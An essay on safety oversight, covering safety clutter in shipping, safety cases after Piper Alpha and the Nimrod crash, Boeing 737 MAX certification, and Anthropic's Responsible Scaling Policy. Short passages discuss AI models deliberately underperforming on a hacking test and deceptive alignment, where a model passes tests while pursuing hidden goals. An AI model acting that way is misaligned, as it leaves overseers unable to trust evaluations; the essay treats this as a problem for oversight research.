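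The fall in injuries may also partly reflect smaller crews, because the researchers counted injuries per 1,000 vessels and crews complained of reduced staffing. If a ferry cuts its crew from five to four and each person's risk stays the same, injuries per vessel fall by 20 percent.

Still, the code probably did improve safety in some ways. Managers said they could not win a contract if they spent more on safety than the law required, so a legal duty was often the only way to get a safety measure paid for. Størkersen and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found shipping had become more safety-oriented and better for the environment since the 1990s.

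### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers a useful way to sort these effects. It defines safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments, and the safety of work as the actual prevention of injury. An evacuation drill is safety work that probably makes a crew safer. A checklist that an officer fills in three days late is also safety work, but it cannot make the job safer because the job is already done.

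In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained why regulators, like the auditors Power described, end up overseeing safety work instead of the safety of work. The safety of work depends on whether people have the right tools, surroundings, colleagues and methods, which can change from one day to the next. Rae described roadside repair crews so hard to find that their own company had to phone the supervisor to ask where they were. Provan had seen the paperwork that results, including a 26-page document on spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store.

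Rae, Provan and their colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for safety work that makes nobody safer. They wrote that it builds up when organizations do the same thing twice, apply a rule where it isn't relevant, or specify a simple task in too much detail. Clutter tends to grow because an accident gives people a reason to add a procedure, but they rarely have an occasion to remove one. The ship's captain Nic Gardner applied the idea to shipping in *When sea safety becomes unsafe* (2021), which lists audits and regulations alongside accidents as causes of clutter.

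Deciding which procedures are clutter is much harder. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, held three focus groups and visited 11 construction sites. They distinguish activities that are worthless in themselves from useful ones that a company carries out badly, which it should fix rather than remove. They also acknowledge that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries. Rae and Provan point out that an organization has to convince outsiders that it is doing enough about safety before they will let it operate, so even a form that does nothing for safety may have a purpose.

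### Whether anyone lost a skill

One of the Norwegian seafarers said seamanship now lay "between two loose-leaf binders." But none of these studies tested whether seafarers had become worse at their jobs, and the interviews suggest that many still used their old skills. One company's manual set a fixed course for each route without considering wind or current, so experienced navigators broke the rule and chose their own courses. Almklov and colleagues say practical knowledge lost status and influence but did not necessarily go out of use. They mention de-skilling only as a possibility over time.

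The studies give much better evidence of wasted time, false records and resentment than of lost seamanship. Wasted time can itself be dangerous, since even a skilled navigator can hit a rock while answering an email.

Skill would probably atrophy first among newcomers who learned the job from the manual, since captains who trained before 1998 still know what to do when a procedure is bad. *Re-boxing seamanship*, a study of 15 seafarers on two offshore service vessels, comes closest to examining this problem. The seafarers thought that new technology, written procedures and the way newcomers were trained were all pushing professional skill aside. The study could not separate these causes and did not establish their overall effect on safety.

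To show that skills have atrophied, researchers would have to test navigators without the manual. They could use a simulator with a strong current and a broken electronic chart, and have experienced captains score the navigators without knowing where each had trained. They would need to compare navigators with equal years at sea, some from ships with thick manuals and some from ships with thin ones. Both groups would need to have worked with similar electronic equipment, because a navigator who has always had satellite positioning may be poor at reading a coastline regardless of the manual. Norway's coastal fishing crews, who did not have to run a formal safety management system until 2018, would have made a useful comparison, though fishing is different work.

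An AI company could run this kind of test more cheaply. It could train some models to hold back on a hacking test, mix their attempts with those of models making a full effort, and measure how often its testers can tell them apart. Repeating this every year with new staff would show whether they were still learning to interpret a model's attempts or only learning to fill in the form.

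## Written safety arguments: Piper Alpha and the Nimrod crash

Shipping companies write procedures, and auditors check that crews follow them. Operators in several other dangerous British industries have the harder task of writing a safety case, which argues that their system is safe enough and which a regulator can dispute. Britain required safety cases on offshore oil platforms after managers' unwritten judgment had failed badly there. The military later adopted them, and one of the worst covered an aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006.

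### Claim, argument, evidence, assumptions

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence might be test results, maintenance records or calculations, and the argument explains why it supports the claim that the system is safe. The manual relies heavily on Tim Kelly of the University of York, who observed that authors often pile up evidence and neglect the argument. Any argument also rests on assumptions, which the author may not notice making.

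Suppose a ferry company wants to avoid another disaster like the Herald of Free Enterprise. It fits a light on the bridge that turns green when the bow doors are shut, then writes a safety case for the ferry.

| Part | Ferry example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ferry will sail with its doors open less than once in 50 years |
| Evidence | The crew forgets to shut the doors before 1 departure in 1,000; in tests, the light wrongly turned green for 1 open door in 100 |
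| Argument | The ferry sails with open doors only if both failures coincide, which is 1 departure in 100,000; with five departures a day, that is once in about 55 years |
| Assumption | The captain always checks the light |

If the captain skips the check one time in ten, perhaps when the ferry is late, the ferry will sail with open doors about once every five years (0.001 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] ≈ 1 departure in 9,200). The tests and the original arithmetic were correct, but the result was wrong by a factor of eleven. The deckhands probably know how often the captain looks at the light, but a consultant writing the safety case in an office would have to ask them.

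### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Workers had been servicing a pump. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*, the disaster would not have happened if someone had properly sealed off the pump, for instance with a metal plate.

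The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to find out why the platform had been so unsafe. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen judged their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The inspectors had found some faults over the years, and the government had successfully prosecuted Occidental for some of them. But the energy secretary told Parliament that the system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). An inspector who samples equipment can miss a company's failure to control its repair work.

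More detailed rules would not have solved this. British safety law had traditionally prescribed a specific remedy for each known danger, usually after an accident, and regulators could not keep up with new technology.

Occidental's own judgment had been no better. In a 2018 speech reported by Energy Voice, Cullen said that managers had rejected fireproofing and undersea shutoff valves as impractical. They relied instead on emergency valves and a water-spray system, and the first explosion wrecked both. They had never systematically worked out what could go wrong but had "merely relied on a qualitative opinion." A bad decision was harder to challenge because it rested on the unwritten judgment of experienced people, and Cullen wanted them to write down their reasons so that somebody could dispute them.

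Under Cullen's remedy, the operator would stay responsible for safety. It would identify its own hazards and show how it controlled them in a safety case, which the regulator would keep reviewing. Cullen also meant the safety case to be how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities." Regulations in 1992 made safety cases compulsory offshore. An operator had to reduce each risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable," which roughly means until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

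### Whether safety cases worked

Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale, but this is weak evidence for safety cases. If such disasters would otherwise have happened once every 30 years on average, Britain would still have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding one between 1992 and 2026 (e^(−34/30) ≈ 0.32). Safety cases were also only part of the reform. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government moved offshore safety to a different regulator. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* describes an industry that the oil companies had run "virtually on their own terms," so almost any serious oversight might have helped.

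Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, treat the method's effectiveness as an open question. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, says in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that there is almost no evidence they are effective.

Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in London, which killed 31 people. Railway companies already had to write safety cases, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts what witnesses told him about them. A senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write them "completely ineffective." Another former inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the case itself was any good. Some executives had been surprised by how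 much their employees could contribute. Within about a decade of Piper Alpha, then, many companies were writing safety cases for the regulator rather than to examine their own dangers.

### The Nimrod fire

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, finished refueling in midair over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The pilots turned toward Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

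The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during refueling, run back along the fuselage into a compartment called a dry bay, and touched a duct carrying engine air at about 400 degrees Celsius. The manufacturer had installed the duct around 1969, and its successor company added permanent refueling equipment around 1989. The danger had therefore existed for years when officials ordered a safety case meant to identify such hazards.

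The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. These are Haddon-Cave's figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

### How three organizations approved it

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* blames three organizations. BAE Systems, by then the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defense company QinetiQ was supposed to give independent advice. People at all three assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

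Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because both the aircraft and its use had changed. The aircraft had carried its permanent refueling equipment for only about half of that time, and the RAF had begun using its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s.

BAE's staff rushed the work. They left 40 percent of the hazards "open," meaning unresolved, and 30 percent "unclassified." Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both. For many of the open hazards, they wrote only a vague recommendation for further work.

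At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organizations the impression that it had finished, and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. Both could have found this in the reports, but the ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the crucial meeting, and later signed off on the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

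The ministry's team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "tolerable." In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture should have been a "wake up call." Cullen said in 2018 that signs of danger very often come before major accidents.

Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team at the time, later accepted part of this account. According to Army Technology, he told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault.

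### What the crews and mechanics knew

The Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up after the review, lists several statements in the safety case that were simply false.

| What the authors wrote | What was true | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The dry bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Anyone who knew the compartment |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight | Aircrew |
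| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition | Mechanics |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every two weeks | Mechanics, or the RAF's own records |

At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. The estimate may have covered fewer couplings than the count, which would narrow the gap between them, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

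The Nimrods were based at RAF Kinloss in Scotland. None of the crews or engineers there helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The complete version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton, in northern England. The people who knew the aircraft did not correct the document because they had never seen it.

Most of what the Nimrod safety case omitted was not tacit. A pilot could have explained in one sentence that the duct stayed on during flight. Nobody had asked for this knowledge, which Harry Collins would call relational. The RAF already had some of the omitted information on file, including reports that fuel could spill from the tank during refueling and seep back into the fuselage.

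The staff at Kinloss might not have spotted the fatal combination either. Haddon-Cave says that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s "did not ring alarm bells" because people had grown used to them. A mechanic who has fixed dozens of harmless leaks has reason to treat the next one as routine. The crews and mechanics had the right facts, but someone still needed to work out what would happen when the leaks, the duct and the refueling were combined, as a good safety case requires.

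Haddon-Cave reached a similar conclusion. He believes a competent safety case would have prevented the crash, and he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Nimrod's poor safety case did not create the hazard, and the aircraft would probably have kept flying without it. But readers who were told that the dry bay had fire protection had less reason to worry about a fire there.

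The Nimrod crash had causes other than the paperwork. The part of the ministry that maintained equipment was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) quotes a former senior RAF officer who said that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Decisions had moved from the people who knew the aircraft to people in distant offices, and a shorter document would not have changed that.

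He wanted his reforms to bring practitioners back into the work. He recommended that the military write its own safety cases, keep them short and give frontline crews and mechanics a major role. He also proposed calling them "risk cases," since their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. (Anthropic has made a similar change, from showing that it meets a set standard to reporting how much risk its models pose.) The Military Aviation Authority now refuses to supply a template, because people could fill one in without thinking.

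### Leveson's objection

Leveson's main criticism of safety cases, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that they invite confirmation bias. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blogger's report of one of her talks, describes her alternative, which is for engineers to analyze hazards while they are still designing the system, with the goal of "exploration" instead of confirmation. She argues that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that there are none.

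The regulator may develop the same bias from reading a well-organized argument for safety. Many safety cases use diagrams that put the main claim, such as "the aircraft is safe," at the top and link supporting claims below it. Haddon-Cave, who had seen diagrams several yards long, noticed that they could have this effect and warned that readers find "a false comfort in complexity."

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call the broader problem of safety activities that reassure people without good reason "probative blindness". Suppose, for example, that an outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an aircraft is safe. If reviewers approve 95 percent of safe aircraft and 90 percent of unsafe ones, their approval should raise her confidence only to 81 percent (0.76 ÷ 0.94). If they approved just 30 percent of unsafe aircraft, it should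 raise her confidence to 93 percent (0.76 ÷ 0.82). QinetiQ signed off on the Nimrod reports without reading them, so it would have approved a bad safety case as readily as a good one, and its signature should not have changed anyone's confidence that the aircraft was safe.

Habli and colleagues reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the design. But they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also point out that the same questions apply to any safety activity. An engineer who looks for hazards during design, as Leveson recommends, may also hope not to find any.

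In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the bias, if it was such a big problem, did not badly affect the company engineers who check aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes later cast doubt on that system, which makes his example less convincing now.

A better reply is that a company can write a safety case for people to challenge. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a defense in court, which has to survive cross-examination. Kelly says the system needs some people who are good at writing a case and others who are good at finding its flaws, and that the critics are often missing. Kelly and John McDermid, also at York, recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled," not that "the system is safe," and stating where more work is needed. In the ferry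 example, the company would write down that the captain must check the light and then ask the deckhands how the ship could still sail with its doors open.

This depends on the critic doing the job. QinetiQ already had the title of independent adviser. A useful critic needs time to read the case, access to the people who run the system, the power to withhold approval, and the knowledge to recognize a weak argument. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the lessons of the Nimrod case in its guide for inspectors. This should help, though inspectors could come to treat a list of old mistakes as another checklist.

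### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls these "alignment safety cases" and describes them as a growing field of research. International research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus include them, but much of the published work is still theoretical sketches, not complete cases for models in use.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that this work departs from many basic methods of older safety-critical industries, which limits its effectiveness. It works through an example with two hazards. The first is a model helping somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model seems to share its developers' goals but is pursuing different ones.

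A safety case could help the hypothetical researcher who distrusts her model's low score on a hacking test. It would claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and cite the score as evidence. This argument holds only if the model tried as hard as it could, which she doubts. Anyone writing a competent safety case would have to state this assumption and look for evidence of it. That would be a good reason to talk to her, but BAE had an equally good reason to talk to the mechanics at Kinloss.

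It is harder to argue that a model is not deceptively aligned, because a model that was good at deception would pass many of the same tests as an honest one. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence of honesty, just as QinetiQ's signature was weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe. The company would need a test that a deceptive model would probably fail, and some reason to believe it would.

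## The Boeing 737 MAX: when the regulator relied on company engineers

The mechanics who knew the Nimrod had no part in its safety case. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's engineers do much of the checking of a new airliner on its behalf because they know the aircraft best. The FAA must still certify every new design, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

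### To whom the engineers answered

The FAA has delegated work to private engineers for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the agency has limited staff and that aircraft have become more complex. Manufacturers often perform more than 90 percent of the certification work. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, but the FAA received warnings about delegation well before the crashes. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency's checks on delegated work often caught paperwork errors and other minor problems instead of serious dangers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and safety specialists warned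 that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own designs correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concludes that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of whom worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a program called Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. Under this program, the FAA authorized the company, which then chose the employees who would act for the agency. Boeing appointed, paid and managed about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives."

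A representative with a problem first had to try to solve it inside Boeing. She could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods, and then had to summarize the conversation for Boeing's unit. This spared the FAA's experts many inquiries, but it also meant they heard less from representatives. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that people in his role used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

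The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. A 2018 law led the FAA to open a central office for delegation in March 2019 and to set up an expert panel to review the program. The law was meant to make delegation more consistent, but the representatives still answered to Boeing.

### What the software did

Boeing wanted to give the 737 larger, more efficient engines to compete with Airbus. The aircraft sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines farther forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a fast, tight test turn, pilots felt the control column go slack, but FAA rules require a smooth feel. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem, so it turned to software called the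 Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. So on March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and had more power to move the stabilizer. According to the House Committee, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures and their effects.

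The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS did this more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. A third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew never learned how the previous crew had regained control.

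### Four seconds

Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognize an MCAS failure in one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds it would move it about 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who deliberately wait before responding to a simulated failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming and what to do about it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected.

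In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic." Boeing's engineers noted this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Boeing was relying on pilots to prevent a disaster, so nearly all of them had to respond quickly. The simulator test showed that even a professional could be too slow, though not that most pilots would be.

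### What reached the FAA

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA by name and sometimes called it new. But in 2013 a group of employees agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative approved the plan. Boeing also stood to lose at least $1 million per aircraft under a contract with Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more.

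About three hours after the managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave the system out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the committee, concluded that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for speed trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly.

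| Who | What they knew | What they lacked or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| At least four authorized representatives | A test pilot had needed more than ten seconds | They did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | MCAS had become more powerful; he approved the change | He did not know about the ten-second test, the reliance on one sensor or the repeated activation |
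| FAA test pilots | MCAS had become more powerful, which affected their flight tests | They did not tell the other FAA offices |
| FAA staff responsible for pilot training | MCAS existed | They learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Boeing was handling the certification of MCAS | It also learned of the redesign only after the first crash |

The FAA originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated that authority to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft. By then, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 certification tasks, up from 28 of 87 in 2013.

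The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA specialists would probably have required an "issue paper," a formal examination of an unusual feature, if they had fully understood MCAS. It believes this paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was about MCAS.

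### Overruled, mistaken or uninformed

Boeing may have overridden engineers who saw the danger. There is good evidence of pressure. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers also rejected an engineer's 2013 proposal to check the measured airspeed against a computed one, partly because of its cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training.

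The evidence that anyone silenced a warning about MCAS is weaker. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether a single failed sensor could affect the system. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated MCAS activation. Boeing reviewed the repeated activation, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments. In the emails that the House Committee describes, colleagues explain the concerns away, but no manager forbids anyone to raise them. A representative who already felt under pressure might still have been reluctant to go to the FAA.

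The colleagues who gave these reassurances were wrong. One replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data was faulty, but it did not do so in either crash. Another engineer didn't think repeated activation was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up "in a large mistrim," with the stabilizer far out of position. He had described how both aircraft would crash but didn't see that it mattered. Boeing's test pilots also discounted the concerns. They were highly skilled but used to looking for faults, which may have made it hard for them to imagine an airline crew being surprised by one. Airline pilots would have been better judges of that, but Boeing had kept MCAS out of their manuals.

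The paperwork made these mistakes harder to catch. Boeing wrote many of the MAX's certification documents by revising those for the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several of them. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment that left out important assumptions recorded in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing also failed to update some certification documents after the redesign. A draft FAA review after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from its safety assessment. Even the chief project engineer didn't know the system's main weaknesses when he approved it. Some of the confusion was deliberate, however, as the 2013 meeting shows.

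For MCAS itself, the record supports mistaken judgment and scattered paperwork more strongly than it supports Boeing overruling its experts. The two problems made each other worse, because Boeing's engineers were confident in the four-second assumption and the outsiders who might have challenged it never saw the ten-second result. Someone at Boeing had written that result down, so it was not tacit knowledge. If a form had required Boeing to report the slowest response in any test, the FAA would have received it. The FAA had trusted people close to the work, as critics of checklists often recommend, and so lost much of its ability to notice when they were wrong.

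The FAA's own experts also had trouble being heard. Managers overruled them on protecting the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the staff responded, and the survey followed two crashes, so it may overstate how common these views were.

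### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including the ways it can fail. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond. Had either rule been in force when the MAX was certified, it should have brought the four-second assumption to the FAA's attention.

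The act also requires the FAA to approve each new authorized representative and bars companies from stopping representatives from talking to FAA staff. A supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. However, they remain company employees. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had made retaliation against them harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

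The FAA kept delegating work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorization for three years. Every finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks.

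### Speaking up and being understood

Local judgment protects the public only if the people who have it can speak against their employer and the overseer can understand them. Suppose the hypothetical researcher who distrusts her model's low hacking score were an AI regulator's representative inside her company. She would need to be able to call the regulator without telling her manager or risking her job. A confidential channel might make the call safer, but someone at the regulator would still have to understand why it is strange for this model to stop after one failed command. The FAA had 24 engineers overseeing Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and some of those engineers were new to the work.

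## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what fixed commitments did inside a company

The FAA trusted the judgment of Boeing's engineers and had few ways to notice when they were wrong. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit its own future judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, set out in advance which safeguards a model would need if it gained certain dangerous abilities, and implied that the company would stop until it had them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped much of that commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says the old commitments had begun to distort the company's safety work. Critics reply that commitments are only useful if the company keeps them when they are inconvenient.

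### If a model can do this, the company must do that

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it described the original as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as having enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, then Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. (Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's protections.) Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

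The 2023 text committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

A footnote in the policy contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research center GovAI, traces how the clause expanded. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate.

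Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous.

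### The third version

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

| | 2023 to early 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic must have them before it proceeds | Anthropic plans some on its own and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
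| If the safeguards are not ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause | Anthropic may proceed, but must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| Reporting | Show that a model is below a threshold or meets the standard for it | A risk report every three to six months, describing how much risk there is |
| Future safety work | ASL-4 and above, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals, which are not "hard commitments" |

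Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, retains this structure and a narrow promise to delay. Anthropic will hold back as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that passes its threshold for automated research, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

A model could pass that threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as passed if automation seemed to be doubling the pace of AI progress, with two years' normal progress in one. Suppose more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of models by 9 each year. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year, not 18. Readers of version 3.0 could have thought the doubling referred to researchers' productivity, which is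 easier to double, so Anthropic announced clearer wording in April on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the commitments achieved

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His account of working under the old policy is frank about the policy's failures. It also argues for a change he had wanted for about a year, and nobody outside the company can check most of it.

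He credits the policy with Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. The company built classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Other teams then had to add the classifiers to the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Someone also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure business partners ran the same checks.

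These people had different managers and different ideas of what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks some of them would not have made the work a priority without a written, public goal, and the defenses would have been weak. The staff member in charge of the policy met regularly with many departments to keep them working toward the same goal. Michigan's hospitals had a similar advantage when nurses could point to a rule that everyone knew and senior people supported. But Karnofsky is unsure whether Anthropic's goal deserved all the effort it received.

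The policy also led staff to write things down. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted to show its board and the public that it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the resulting report, found that collecting information from across the company revealed where the defenses were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed changing how the classifiers worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

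Lord Cullen had hoped safety cases would do this for oil companies. Much of what the report brought together was probably relational knowledge, in Harry Collins's sense, which individual employees had but nobody had asked them to combine.

### What the commitments cost

The old thresholds required a yes or a no, even when the experts couldn't tell. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for automated research, but added that ruling out that threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The verdict alone omitted how much it depended on personal judgment, though Anthropic disclosed the difficulty itself and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

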